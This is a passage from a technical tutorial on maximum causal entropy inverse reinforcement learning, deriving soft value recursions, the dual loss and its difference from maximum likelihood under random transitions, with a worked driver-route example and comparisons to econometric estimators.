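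Strong duality can also fail when the constraints are not linear. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) considers several experts who discount the future at different rates unknown to the observer. The flow constraints then multiply an unknown discount factor by unknown occupancies, and the paper shows that the constrained problem and its dual no longer have the same optimal value. Similarly, when Ziebart and colleagues infer the preferences of several agents in a game, the matching constraints contain products of different agents' policies, so they update one agent at a time and accept that the result may not be optimal.

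### Solving the inner problem backward

We now attach a multiplier θ to the matching constraint, with one component for each feature. The Lagrangian is

L(π, θ) = H(π) + θ·(E_π[Σ φ(s_t, a_t)] − m).

Writing out the entropy and collecting terms gives

L(π, θ) = E_π[Σ (θ·φ(s_t, a_t) − log π_t(a_t | s_t))] − θ·m.

The last term does not depend on the policy. The rest is the expected reward plus the causal entropy of an agent whose reward for each action is θ·φ(s, a). The multipliers therefore act as the weights of a linear reward, and the policy that maximizes L is by definition the soft-optimal policy for that reward.

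To find it, start with one decision. An agent chooses among actions with values Q(a) and receives the value of the chosen action plus the entropy of the choice. Let V = log Σ exp Q(a). For any action probabilities P,

Σ P(a) Q(a) − Σ P(a) log P(a) = V − (relative entropy from P to exp(Q − V)).

This follows from the definition of relative entropy, since the logarithm of exp(Q − V) is Q − V. Relative entropy is never negative, so the agent can obtain at most V, and it obtains V only with the softmax policy P(a) = exp(Q(a) − V). *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) uses a form of this result that also covers continuous actions and credits it to a 1976 paper by Donsker and Varadhan.

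A sequence of decisions reduces to single decisions if we work backward. On the last move, an agent in state s faces one choice, with Q(s, a) = θ·φ(s, a). Earlier moves affect how often the agent arrives in s, but not which action is best there. So the softmax is best in every state, and arriving in s is worth V(s). On the move before, each action is worth its own reward plus the expected value of the state it leads to, and the agent again faces one choice. Repeating the step back to the start gives

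Q_t(s, a) = θ·φ(s, a) + E[V_{t+1}(s′) | s, a],

V_t(s) = log Σ_a exp Q_t(s, a),

π_t(a | s) = exp(Q_t(s, a) − V_t(s)),

with V equal to zero after the last move. V is the soft value and Q is the soft action value.

None of this requires concavity, so the recursion finds the global maximum for any θ. Gleave and Toyer derive the same equations by setting derivatives to zero, which alone would not rule out a saddle point. They add a multiplier for each state to make the action probabilities sum to 1, and the soft value is 1 minus the ratio of that multiplier to the probability of visiting the state. They also note that their formula for the policy, before they rewrite it as a recursion, would require listing exponentially many trajectories. The recursion visits each state and action once per move.

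For the driver at θ = ln 2, the soft action values at the junction are ln 2 for B and 2 ln 2 for C, so the junction's soft value is ln(2 + 4) = ln 6. At the start, the soft action values are 0 for left and ln 6 for right, so the soft value is ln(1 + 6) = ln 7. Under the softmax policy, the driver turns right with probability 6/7 and takes C at the junction with probability 4/6 = 2/3. The most random match has the same probabilities.

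The largest value of the Lagrangian for a given θ is therefore the soft value at the start minus θ·m. This is the dual loss in its general form:

g(θ) = V_1(start) − θ·m.

If the starting state varies, V_1(start) stands for its average over starting states. Gleave and Toyer show that in a deterministic world with one starting state, the soft value at the start equals the log of the partition function. In that case, g(θ) becomes log Z(θ) − θm, as in the single choice of route. The driver's ln 7 is log Z, with Z = 7. Ziebart and colleagues write the recursion in terms of partition functions, one for each state and one for each action in a state. Replacing the log of the sum with the maximum turns their algorithm into ordinary value iteration, the standard method for computing an optimal policy.

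The recursion treats choice and chance differently. It combines the values of the agent's own options by taking the log of a sum of exponentials, and the values of an action's possible results by taking a plain average. In the driver example, route C is closed on half of all days and θ is still ln 2. The junction has soft value ln 6 when C is open and ln 2 when only B is available. Turning right is worth the average, (ln 6 + ln 2)/2, or about 1.24, and the driver turns right with probability 0.78.

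The 2008 approximation, which weights each route by its transition probabilities, instead gives a 4/5 probability of turning right. C would then be open on 3/4 of the trips that turn right, although it is open on only half of all days. The approximation treats the roadworks as if the driver could influence them in her favor.

The recursion also works with continuous states and actions, where an integral replaces the sum. If the transitions are linear with normally distributed noise and the features are quadratic, the soft values are quadratic, and the policy is a normal distribution around a linear response to the state. Ziebart and colleagues used this case to learn to hover a simulated helicopter from five flights of 100 time steps, generated by a controller with noisy, suboptimal actions. Maximum margin planning, a competing method, is designed to find a cost under which the demonstrations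 are optimal. It performed poorly because no cost had an optimal flight that matched the demonstrated features. The maximum causal entropy policy matched the demonstrations' expected cost by construction. An ordinary optimal controller that used the learned cost did at least as well under the true cost, and often better. Ziebart and colleagues attribute that guarantee to the quadratic form of the cost, so it may not hold for other problems.

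### What a deviation costs

The recursion also gives an exact price for using a policy other than the soft-optimal one. Let J(π) be the expected reward plus causal entropy of a policy π under the reward θ·φ, and let π_θ be the soft-optimal policy. The policy formula and the definition of Q together give

θ·φ(s_t, a_t) = log π_θ(a_t | s_t) + V_t(s_t) − E[V_{t+1}(s′) | s_t, a_t].

Now add this up over a trajectory and average over the trajectories that π produces. The expected value after each move cancels the average value of the state the policy reaches next, so only the value at the start survives:

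E_π[Σ θ·φ(s_t, a_t)] = V_1(start) + E_π[Σ log π_θ(a_t | s_t)].

Adding the causal entropy of π to both sides and rearranging gives

V_1(start) − J(π) = E_π[Σ log(π_t(a_t | s_t) / π_θ(a_t | s_t))].

The probability of a trajectory is the product of its action probabilities and its transition probabilities. Both policies act in the same decision process, so the transition probabilities cancel in the ratio. The right side is therefore the relative entropy from the trajectory distribution of π to that of π_θ. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) give this identity and note that the relative entropy is a sum with one term for each move. Each term measures how far the two policies' action probabilities differ, averaged over the states that π visits.

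For the driver at θ = ln 2, the two relative entropies from the single choice of route can now be split by move. The policy that always turns right has a relative entropy of 0.273, of which ln(7/6), or 0.154, comes from never turning left and the other 0.119 comes from taking B too often at the junction. The copy of the record has a relative entropy of 0.357. Only 0.068 of this comes from the start, where the copy turns right with probability 5/7 instead of 6/7, and the remaining 0.290 comes from never taking B.

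The identity gives a second proof that the softmax policy solves the matching problem, without a Lagrangian and without convexity. Suppose that for some θ the soft-optimal policy matches m. Every other matching policy earns the same expected reward, θ·m. The rewards cancel, leaving

H(π_θ) − H(π) = relative entropy from the trajectories of π to those of π_θ.

The right side is never negative, and it is zero only if the two policies produce the same trajectories. So π_θ has more causal entropy than any matching policy that behaves differently. The same equation held for the single choice of route, and it now holds with random transitions as well. The proof assumes that some θ makes the soft-optimal policy match the feature counts, which the two requirements for strong duality guarantee.

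The same identity shows that, at any θ, the dual loss exceeds the entropy of a matching policy by the relative entropy from that policy to π_θ. At θ = 0, the driver's dual loss is 1.099 and the policy that always turns right has entropy 0.683, so its relative entropy to the equal-probability model is 0.416.

Ziebart and colleagues also use a game to justify maximum causal entropy. A forecaster assigns probabilities to each action before seeing it, and its loss is minus the log of the probability it gave to the action that occurs. An opponent then picks any policy with the known feature counts. If the forecaster uses π_θ, the matching soft-optimal policy, the second equation in the derivation above shows that its expected loss is V_1(start) − θ·m against every matching policy. In the driver's case, the expected loss is 0.956 whether she copies the record, always turns right or follows any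 other matching policy. A forecaster who uses anything else has a higher expected loss if the opponent plays π_θ. Maximum causal entropy therefore gives the lowest worst-case expected loss.

This argument assumes that the forecaster knows only the feature counts, so Shalizi's objection that a data analyst has the full record applies here too. The argument does not assume that people like randomness.

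### Softmax over ordinary values

The step-by-step method that the 2008 paper argued against applies the softmax to ordinary optimal values, which leave out future entropy. At θ = ln 2, the best route from the junction is C, worth 2 ln 2, so the driver turns left with probability 1/(1 + 4) = 1/5. At the junction, she still takes C with probability 2/3.

| At θ = ln 2 | Route A | Route B | Route C | Mean miles |
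|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax over soft values | 1/7 | 2/7 | 4/7 | 10/7 |
| Softmax over ordinary values | 1/5 | 4/15 | 8/15 | 4/3 |

The ordinary-value model misses the demonstrated mean, but it matches if we raise its weight θ to about 0.84. The probabilities of A, B and C are then 0.158, 0.255 and 0.587, and their entropy is 0.953, slightly below the maximum of 0.956. The two models make similar predictions here, but the ordinary-value model infers a reward per mile about 20 percent larger from the same seven trips.

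The names for these models vary. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses "Boltzmann-rational" for the softmax over ordinary values and "maximal causal entropy" for the softmax over soft values. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) uses "Boltzmann" for the softmax over soft values.

At the start, the ordinary-value driver values the right turn as if she would always take C afterwards, but she takes B one time in three. The soft-optimal driver allows for her randomness and also gives it a positive value. The junction is worth ln 6, or 1.79, to her, of which 1.16 is expected reward and 0.64 is entropy. Taking C with certainty would be worth 1.39.

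Whether an agent should value its own randomness is disputable. Expected utility theory values a lottery at the weighted average of its outcomes, and the soft value is higher than that average. But without the entropy term, adding an option can lower the softmax agent's value. The driver's junction would be worth 1.16 with both routes open and 1.39 with only C open. Pitis argues that the averaging rule should apply to chance, which the agent cannot control, but not to the agent's own choices. On this view, the entropy term is the value of being able to choose an outcome instead of having one imposed.

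Pitis derives the soft values from conditions on choice. The ratio of two actions' probabilities may depend only on the difference between their values. An action's probability may depend only on how much value the agent would lose without it. Better actions must have higher probabilities, and improving an option must never lower the value of the choice. If the agent values chance events by expected utility and has at least three actions, only the softmax policy with soft values, at some temperature, satisfies these conditions. The driver's junction illustrates the second condition. Removing B lowers the soft value from ln 6 to ln 4, a loss of ln(3/2), and the probability of B is 1 − exp(−ln(3/2)) = 1/3.

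Pitis acknowledges that the condition on removing actions is strong and that the proof relies heavily on it. The condition on ratios is unsuitable when actions are near copies. If C has ten lanes and the modeler lists each as a separate action, then at θ = ln 2 the soft value of the junction rises from ln 6 to ln 42, and the probability of turning right rises from 0.86 to 0.98. The ordinary-value driver still turns right with probability 4/5, because ten copies of the best route are no better than one. Neither model is right for every list of actions, but the taxi data in the 2008 paper favored the one that accounts for the choices still ahead.

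### Temperature

All of these formulas give one unit of entropy the same value as one unit of reward. A temperature β > 0 makes that exchange rate explicit. The agent maximizes expected reward plus β times causal entropy, and the solution becomes

V_t(s) = β log Σ_a exp(Q_t(s, a)/β), π_t(a | s) = exp((Q_t(s, a) − V_t(s))/β).

At a low temperature, the agent almost always takes the best action, and the soft values approach the ordinary optimal values. At a high temperature, reward has little effect on its choices. The table below keeps the driver's weight at ln 2 and changes only the temperature. The last column gives the weight that would match the demonstrated mean at each temperature.

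| Temperature | Route A | Route B | Route C | Mean miles | Weight that matches 10/7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.76 | 1.71 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 1.43 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 1.23 | 1.39 |

The matching weight is always ln 2 times the temperature. Dividing the agent's whole objective by β leaves the best policy unchanged, but the weights become θ/β and the temperature becomes 1. Demonstrations can therefore determine only the ratio θ/β. *Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes in High-Dimensional State Space* (Zeng, Hong and Garcia, 2024) uses this rescaling to set the temperature to 1 from the start. The dual loss at temperature β and weight θ is β times the dual loss at temperature 1 and weight θ/β, and a deviation lowers the original objective by β times the relative entropy.

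Zeng and colleagues derive the entropy term from a penalty on processing information. The penalty is α times the relative entropy from the agent's policy to a default policy that picks all actions with equal probability. They can replace it with entropy and a constant because every state in their model offers the same actions and the process never ends. The same replacement would change the driver's problem, since a left turn skips the junction. With the original penalty and equal default probabilities at each fork, an agent at θ = 0 would take A half of the time, as under the step-by-step method.

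In the economists' account, the agent does not value randomness, and the temperature measures the spread of the part of the reward that the observer cannot see. Zeng and colleagues cite the result that the two models coincide if the unseen part of each action's reward follows a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, with variance π²/6 (here π is the number 3.14…). That variance corresponds to a temperature of 1. Doubling the temperature doubles the spread of the unseen part and quadruples its variance. A driver with strong preferences and many unobserved reasons for her choices can look exactly like one with weak preferences and few such reasons.

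Comparing weights between two drivers is therefore ambiguous. The driver with the larger weight on main-road miles may care more about them or may choose more consistently. Ratios of weights within one fit avoid this problem because the temperature cancels. If a second feature counted tolls in dollars and had a weight of −0.5, and miles had a weight of 0.69, the driver would pay about $1.40 in tolls for one more main-road mile.

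β is the temperature in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's notation but the inverse temperature in Pitis's, where a larger β means a more consistent agent. Pitis's result that an agent's expected reward never falls as β grows therefore means that it never falls as the temperature drops. Consistent with this result, the driver's mean mileage in the table, and with it her expected reward, is highest at the lowest temperature.

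## When the dual problem is maximum likelihood and when it is not

For a single choice among routes, the dual loss and the average negative log-likelihood are the same function of θ. In sequential decisions, the dual loss is the soft value at the start minus θ·m, so it depends on the demonstrations only through their average feature counts m, while the negative log-likelihood depends on every recorded state and action. The two functions differ by one term, which measures how much better or worse than expected chance events turned out for the demonstrator.

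### Telescoping the log-likelihood

By the recursion for soft values, the negative log probability of a single action is

−log π_t(a_t | s_t) = V_t(s_t) − θ·φ(s_t, a_t) − E[V_{t+1}(s′) | s_t, a_t].

The last term is the soft value the agent could expect before the random transition. The state it actually reached may be worth more or less than that. The difference is the transition residual,

δ_t = V_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) − E[V_{t+1}(s′) | s_t, a_t],

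which is positive after good luck and negative after bad luck. We can therefore replace the expected value with V_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) − δ_t:

−log π_t(a_t | s_t) = V_t(s_t) − V_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) − θ·φ(s_t, a_t) + δ_t.

Now add this up over the trajectory. Every soft value after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the value after the last move is zero. Only the first one survives:

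−Σ log π_t(a_t | s_t) = V_1(s_1) − θ·Σ φ(s_t, a_t) + Σ δ_t.

Averaging over the recorded trajectories gives

average negative log-likelihood = g(θ) + average sum of transition residuals.

If the starting state is random, g(θ) contains the average of V_1 over the possible starts, and the sum includes one more residual, the difference between V_1(s_1) and that average. At a temperature β other than 1, the left side is multiplied by β. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove the identity in this general form, for continuous as well as discrete states and actions.

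In the driver example, route C is closed on half of all days. At θ = ln 2, the junction has value ln 6 when C is open and ln 2 when it is closed. The residual is half the difference, so it is 0.549 when the driver finds C open and −0.549 when the driver finds it closed. A left turn involves no chance, so its residual is zero. The table lists every possible trip, with probabilities from the soft-optimal policy at θ = ln 2.

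| Trip | Probability | V_1 − θ × miles | Residual | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left (route A) | 0.224 | 1.496 | 0 | 1.496 |
| Right, C open, takes B | 0.129 | 0.803 | 0.549 | 1.352 |
| Right, C open, takes C | 0.259 | 0.110 | 0.549 | 0.659 |
| Right, C closed, takes B | 0.388 | 0.803 | −0.549 | 0.254 |
| Average | | 0.779 | 0 | 0.779 |

The second and fourth trips have the same mileage, so they contribute equally to the dual loss. Their likelihoods differ because B was the only option on one of the trips.

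### With the demonstrator's true distribution, the residuals average to zero

If we could average over all the trajectories a demonstrator might produce, instead of a few recorded ones, the next state would follow the transition probabilities. The average residual would then be zero after every state and action, so the two losses would be equal at every θ.

This argument requires the demonstrator to act in the decision process that the modeler assumes, but not to be soft-optimal. A driver who always turns right, or who picks routes by some rule the model cannot express, also has residuals that average to zero. If the modeler believed that C was open on nine days out of ten, the residuals would stay negative on average no matter how many trips the observer recorded.

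Because the losses are equal, they have the same minimizers even when no weights reproduce the demonstrator's behavior. In that case, minimizing either loss gives the soft-optimal policy whose trajectory distribution is closest to the demonstrator's in relative entropy.

### With deterministic transitions, the residuals vanish

If every action has only one possible result, the agent always reaches the state it expected. Every residual is then zero, so the two losses agree for any set of demonstrations, even a single trajectory.

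Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that if only the starting state is random, the negative log-likelihood still equals a dual loss, but one that uses the recorded starting states instead of the true starting distribution. The 2008 taxi model used this kind of loss.

The residuals also vanish, even with random transitions and little data, when the reward for each action is the log of its probability under some policy. On the last move, the soft value of each state is the log of the sum of the action probabilities, which is log 1, or zero. The move before then has no future value to add, so its soft values are also zero, and so on back to the start. Since all soft values are zero, the value of the next state always equals its expected value, whichever transition occurs.

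Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour conclude that fitting a class of policies directly by maximum likelihood, without any reward, is the same as solving the dual problem over these log-probability rewards. They call the rewards myopic, because the agent gains nothing by planning ahead. The result does not establish the equivalence for linear rewards, because the probabilities in each state must sum to 1, which ordinary feature weights do not ensure.

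### With finite data and random transitions, the two problems differ

Suppose the driver makes her usual seven trips, two on A and five on C, in the world where C is closed on half of all days. She turns right five times and finds C open every time, which has probability 1/32. The mean is still 10/7 miles.

Solving the dual problem gives the weight at which the soft-optimal policy averages 10/7 miles. A driver who always turns right and takes C whenever it is open would average only 1.5 miles, because C is closed half the time. Since 10/7 is close to that maximum, the dual solution is θ ≈ 2.49, a strong preference for main roads. The maximum likelihood estimate, θ ≈ 1.05, is instead the weight that makes the driver's observed choices most probable, given the roads she found open.

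The residuals account for the difference. Finding C open has a residual of ½ ln(1 + exp(θ)), which grows with θ. The negative log-likelihood adds this amount for five of the seven trips, so it penalizes large weights more than the dual loss does. Minimizing the dual loss in effect counts the five trips on which C happened to be open as evidence of the driver's preferences.

A modeler who did not know how often C closes might estimate it from the same record. Because C was open on all five days, the estimate would be that it never closes. The model would then be deterministic, and both methods would return θ = ln 2, or 0.69. In general, the residuals cancel at every θ if, at each move, the recorded results of each action have exactly the frequencies that the model assumes. Estimating the transition probabilities from the record in this way makes the two problems identical, but it also makes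 the driver's luck part of the model of the roads.

The difference shrinks with more data. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the residuals of different moves are uncorrelated under the policy's own distribution. Each residual also has mean zero, so their average over n trips typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. At θ = ln 2, the residual of one trip has a standard deviation of 0.48, while the average has a standard deviation of 0.18 over seven trips and 0.005 over 10,000 trips.

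### A likelihood with more than one valley

The dual loss g(θ) is convex whether or not the transitions are random. For a fixed policy, the Lagrangian is linear in θ, and g(θ) is the maximum of the Lagrangian over policies. A maximum of linear functions is convex.

The residuals are not guaranteed to be convex in θ. Each soft value is convex, but a residual is one soft value minus an average of several, and the difference between two convex functions need not be convex. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a small example in which the residuals are far enough from convex that the log-likelihood is not concave.

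Their decision process has two states, x and y, and two actions, a and b. The agent starts in x and makes two moves. On the first move, action a always leads to y, while action b leads to x or y with probability 1/2 each. The first move gives no reward. On the second move, action a gives reward θ_x in state x and θ_y in state y, and action b gives none. The data consist of one trajectory, in which the agent chose b, landed in y and chose a.

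Take the weights θ_x = 2 and θ_y = 4. The soft values before the second move are

V_2(x) = ln(1 + e²) = 2.127 and V_2(y) = ln(1 + e⁴) = 4.018.

On the first move, action a is worth 4.018, and action b is worth the average of the two, 3.073. The soft value at the start is ln(e^4.018 + e^3.073) = 4.346. The recorded trajectory earned θ_y = 4, so

dual loss = 4.346 − 4 = 0.346.

For the likelihood, the first choice contributes 4.346 − 3.073 = 1.274 (the small discrepancy is due to rounding), and the second contributes 4.018 − 4 = 0.018. Hence

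negative log-likelihood = 1.274 + 0.018 = 1.292.

The difference, 0.946, is the residual for landing in y instead of x, or 4.018 − 3.073.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour compare the negative log-likelihood at (2, 4), (−4, 2) and their midpoint (−1, 3), where it is 1.292, 1.480 and 1.643 respectively. The value at the midpoint is higher than at both ends, so the function is neither convex nor quasiconvex, a weaker property that requires only that a function never rise above the larger of its end values along a line segment. The dual loss at the same points is 0.346, 0.426 and 0.275, which is lowest at the midpoint.

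Extending the line through these three points in both directions shows what this means for a search.

| θ_x | θ_y | Dual loss | Residual | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0 | 1.228 | 0.347 | 1.575 |
| −7 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.656 | 1.387 |
| −4 | 2 | 0.426 | 1.054 | 1.480 |
| −1 | 3 | 0.275 | 1.368 | 1.643 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.346 | 0.946 | 1.292 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.700 | 0 | 0.700 |
| 8 | 6 | 1.315 | −0.999 | 0.316 |

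Along this line, the dual loss has a single valley, while the negative log-likelihood has a shallow valley near (−7, 1), a hump near (−1, 3) and then a long descent toward zero. A downhill search along the line from (−10, 0) would stop in the shallow valley at about 1.39, although much better weights lie beyond the hump. A modeler who can vary only one combination of the weights could therefore get stuck. If both weights can move freely, this example has no false valley, because raising θ_x always lowers the negative log-likelihood.

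Minimizing the two losses also leads to opposite first moves. The recorded agent reached y and chose a there, so the average counts are 1 for "a in y" and 0 for "a in x". A policy matches these counts only if it always reaches y, which requires choosing a on the first move. The dual loss therefore approaches zero as θ_y grows with θ_x fixed, and the fitted agent almost never chooses b first, although the recorded agent did. At (0, 12), the dual loss is 0.004 and the negative log-likelihood is 5.66. The only advantage of b is a chance of landing in x, so a large θ_x makes the recorded choice of b more likely. At (12, 4), the negative log-likelihood is 0.036 and the dual loss is 4.03.

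One trajectory is far too little data for either conclusion, and the example shows only that convexity can fail. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour do not estimate how often the likelihood has local optima that are not global in realistic problems.

### How the claim of convexity changed

Researchers noticed the difference between the two problems early, but for a long time they mentioned it only in footnotes and asides. In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues wrote that their likelihood was "convex for deterministic MDPs" (the usual word is concave, since they were maximizing it). They added in a footnote that random transitions make the log-likelihood non-convex. There they also sketched a remedy, which was to fit the model to the sampled feature counts, run the resulting policy in the decision process, and use the outcome to improve the counts. This was meant to remove the variation that chance events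 add to the counts, but they left out the details for lack of space.

Two years later, Ziebart and colleagues dropped the qualification in the causal entropy paper. They wrote that, because of convexity, gradient methods "converge to the maximum likelihood estimate of feature weights", and labeled the difference between recorded and predicted feature counts as the gradient of the log-likelihood. The claim is correct if the recorded counts are averages under the known transition probabilities, a condition they mention when discussing whether the counts are achievable. They also warned that counts from small samples are only approximate, but did not connect this to the likelihood.

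Later papers that made comparisons with economics kept the broader claim. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates*, Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues (2021) showed that maximum causal entropy with linear rewards has the same gradient as the standard maximum likelihood method in economics. They wrote both objectives as averages under the expert's own distribution over trajectories, where the residuals cancel.

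Gleave and Toyer's 2022 proof that the two gradients agree replaces the expected soft value of the next state with the soft value of the state that follows in the demonstrations. They warned that this step fails for a finite sample, whose transitions might not match the true probabilities exactly, but called the result a reasonable approximation for large datasets.

Zeng and colleagues (2024) treated the sampled log-likelihood and the telescoped form as separate objectives. They argued that in a large state space the recorded transitions may represent the true ones poorly, which makes the sampled log-likelihood a poor approximation to the true one. They replaced it with an objective based on the telescoped form, in which the soft value appears only at the start. However, an objective that follows the true likelihood more closely need not have a better minimizer. In the roadworks example,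 the telescoped form gives an estimate of 2.49 and the sampled likelihood gives 1.05 from the same seven trips.

In 2026, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour settled the relationship by deriving the exact difference between the dual and the likelihood and proving that only the dual is always convex. The older claim that the two are equivalent still appeared three months later, when Rawat and Rust gave the difference between recorded and predicted feature counts as the gradient of the sampled likelihood, without the correction for random transitions.

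### Choosing between the two estimators

The dual loss is easier to work with. Once a modeler knows the transition probabilities and has computed the average feature counts, they no longer need the individual trajectories. Any descent method with suitable step sizes approaches the minimum from any starting point. For road networks, board games and other settings with little or no randomness, the dual loss gives the maximum likelihood estimate.

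Maximum likelihood works better than feature matching when chance affects outcomes and demonstrations are few. It compares each action with the alternatives available in the state where the agent took it, so a lucky transition does not count as evidence of a preference. Luck can also push the recorded feature averages beyond what any policy can achieve, which is a problem for matching but not for maximum likelihood. However, maximum likelihood requires every recorded state and action, and the search for the maximum may need several starting points.

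Two rewards that lead to the same soft-optimal policy always have the same likelihood, but their dual losses can differ when transitions are random and data are finite. Minimizing the dual loss may then favor one reward over the other for reasons unrelated to the agent's behavior.

After fitting the dual loss, a modeler can check how much luck affected the result by computing the average residual at the fitted weights. In the roadworks example, this average is 0.92 per trip at θ = 2.49. If the fitted model were right, the average over seven trips would have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 0.48. The observed value is nearly two standard deviations from zero, which suggests that luck affected the fit considerably.

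Neither estimator is best in every respect. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour expect maximum likelihood to need fewer demonstrations when the model is correct and transitions are random, but they leave open whether any method can match its accuracy and still be practical to compute.

### Economists fit the likelihood

Economists who study dynamic discrete choice have used the likelihood from the start. Rawat and Rust explain that, in the tradition that began with Rust's 1987 model, the full likelihood of a record is the product of the probabilities of all its choices and transitions. When the transition probabilities do not depend on the reward weights, they do not affect the estimate of θ and can be dropped. Economists call the remaining product of choice probabilities the partial likelihood. With a discount of 1, the negative logarithm of the partial likelihood is the negative log-likelihood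 used here.

Economists differ mainly in how they avoid recomputing soft values for each trial value of θ. Rust's nested fixed point method does recompute them. An outer loop searches for better weights, and at each step an inner loop solves for the soft values. In the usual infinite-horizon version, the number of operations in each inner-loop step grows with the cube of the number of states.

The conditional choice probability method, which Hotz and Miller introduced in 1993, estimates the agent's policy directly from the recorded choices. It then computes, just once, the feature counts and entropy that an agent following that policy could expect after each action. With these held fixed, the soft value of each action is a linear function of θ plus a constant, so the resulting softmax has a convex negative log-likelihood even when transitions are random.

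The driver with roadworks took C every time it was open in her record, so the method assumes that she always takes it when it is open. A right turn then gives 2 miles on half of all days and 1 mile on the other half, an average of 1.5 miles, with no future entropy. The method therefore gives the right turn a value of 1.5θ and gives C an advantage of θ over B at an open junction. The weight that best explains five right turns out of seven and five choices of C out of five is 1.08, close to the maximum likelihood estimate of 1.05.

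The approximation depends on the first estimate of the policy, which is unreliable in states that rarely appear in the record. In 2002, Aguirregabiria and Mira proposed nested pseudo-likelihood, which repeats the procedure, each time using the softmax policy from the previous round as the assumed policy. For the driver, the second round gives 1.05. Rawat and Rust report that if the method converges, it gives the same estimate as maximizing the partial likelihood with the nested fixed point method. Sanghvi and colleagues note that it usually needs fewer than ten rounds, and that each round can update the weights many times without solving the decision process again.

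Sanghvi and colleagues place all these methods in one family. Each maximizes the likelihood of a softmax policy, and they differ only in which policy the agent assumes it will follow later. The nested fixed point method uses the softmax policy itself, while the conditional choice probability method uses the policy estimated from the record. Maximum causal entropy belongs with the nested fixed point method only when the residuals average out or vanish. In the driver example they do neither, and the economists' estimate is 1.05 while the feature-matching estimate is 2.49.

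### Discounting and the pseudo-likelihood

With a discount factor γ below 1, the dual problem and ordinary maximum likelihood differ even in a deterministic world. The soft action value becomes Q_t = θ·φ + γE[V_{t+1}], so the negative log probability of an action contains V_t − γV_{t+1}. Summing along a trajectory leaves a fraction 1 − γ of each soft value after the first.

The cancellation returns if we multiply the term for move t by γ^(t−1) before adding:

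−Σ γ^(t−1) log π_t(a_t | s_t) = V_1(s_1) − θ·Σ γ^(t−1) φ(s_t, a_t) + Σ γ^t δ_t.

The first two terms on the right are the dual loss for discounted feature counts. Gleave and Toyer call the corresponding product the discounted likelihood. It raises the probability of each action to the power γ^(t−1), which moves the factors for later actions toward 1 and so reduces the influence of those actions. With γ = 0.9, the twenty-first action has about an eighth of the weight of the first.

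This is a pseudo-likelihood, because its values over all possible trajectories do not add up to 1. For example, if the driver in her original world without roadworks discounts the second move by 0.9, matching her discounted mileage gives θ = 0.77. At that weight, the discounted likelihoods of the three routes add up to about 1.06. Minimizing the discounted negative log-likelihood also gives 0.77, as the identity implies, but ordinary maximum likelihood gives 0.82.

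The ordinary likelihood weights all recorded choices equally, because each is equally good evidence about the agent, even if the agent cares little about the distant future. The discounted version gives later choices less weight because the matching problem does. Zeng and colleagues use the discounted version, which keeps the link to feature matching. The economists' partial likelihood has no discount weights, even though the agents in their models discount the future. Rawat and Rust give the difference between discounted feature counts as the gradient of this partial likelihood, but it is the gradient of the discounted version.

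## Computing the gradient and fitting the weights

Only very small problems have a solution that we can write down. Fitting θ usually means searching for the lowest point of the dual loss, g(θ) = V_1(start) − θ·m, and the search needs the gradient of g, the vector of its slopes in each weight. Write m_θ for the feature expectation of the soft-optimal policy at θ. Then

∇g(θ) = m_θ − m,

which is the model's average feature counts minus the demonstrator's.

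### Deriving the gradient with the policy held fixed

For a fixed policy π, the Lagrangian H(π) + θ·(E_π[Σ φ] − m) is linear in θ, with slope E_π[Σ φ] − m. Take the soft-optimal policy at θ and keep it while the weights move to some other θ′. Its Lagrangian there cannot exceed g(θ′), the largest value over all policies, so

g(θ′) ≥ g(θ) + (θ′ − θ)·(m_θ − m).

The right side is a straight line in θ′ that touches g at θ and never rises above it. If g is smooth at θ, its slope there equals the line's slope. This is the envelope theorem. A small change in θ changes the best value as if the policy had stayed the same.

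The entropy term makes g smooth because it leaves only one optimal policy for each θ. Without it, the driver's loss would be max(0, 2θ) − 10θ/7. At θ = 0 all her routes tie, so the slope jumps from −10/7 to 4/7.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also show that the distance between g and the line equals the relative entropy from the trajectories of the policy at θ to those of the policy at θ′ (multiplied by the temperature, if that is not 1). For the driver, the line drawn at θ = 0 has the value 0.802 at θ = ln 2, where the actual loss is 0.956. The difference of 0.154 is the relative entropy from the equal-probability model to the fitted one.

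### Deriving it from the soft values

We can also differentiate the recursion that produces the soft values. The derivative of a log of a sum of exponentials is a softmax-weighted average, so

∇V_t(s) = Σ_a π_t(a | s) ∇Q_t(s, a),

∇Q_t(s, a) = φ(s, a) + E[∇V_{t+1}(s′) | s, a],

with ∇V equal to zero after the last move. These are the equations for the feature counts that an agent can expect from a state onward if it follows the softmax policy. At the start, they give ∇V_1(start) = m_θ, and subtracting the derivative of θ·m gives the same gradient as before.

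For the driver at θ = ln 2, the gradient at the junction is 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 2 = 5/3, which is her expected miles from there. The gradient at the start is 1/7 × 0 + 6/7 × 5/3 = 10/7. This matches the record, so the slope of the loss is zero.

This route takes more algebra, but it gives expected future counts for every state and action. Write F_t(s, a) for the counts expected after taking a in s, and F_t(s) for their average over the policy's actions. The difference

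A_t(s, a) = F_t(s, a) − F_t(s)

is the feature advantage, the amount by which an action changes expected future counts. Since log π_t(a | s) = Q_t(s, a) − V_t(s), the feature advantage is also the gradient of the log probability of the action. Gleave and Toyer point out that the derivation extends to a non-linear reward if the reward's own gradient takes the place of φ.

### The sign of the step

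The gradient of the dual loss is model minus demonstrated. To lower the loss we subtract it:

θ ← θ + α (m − m_θ),

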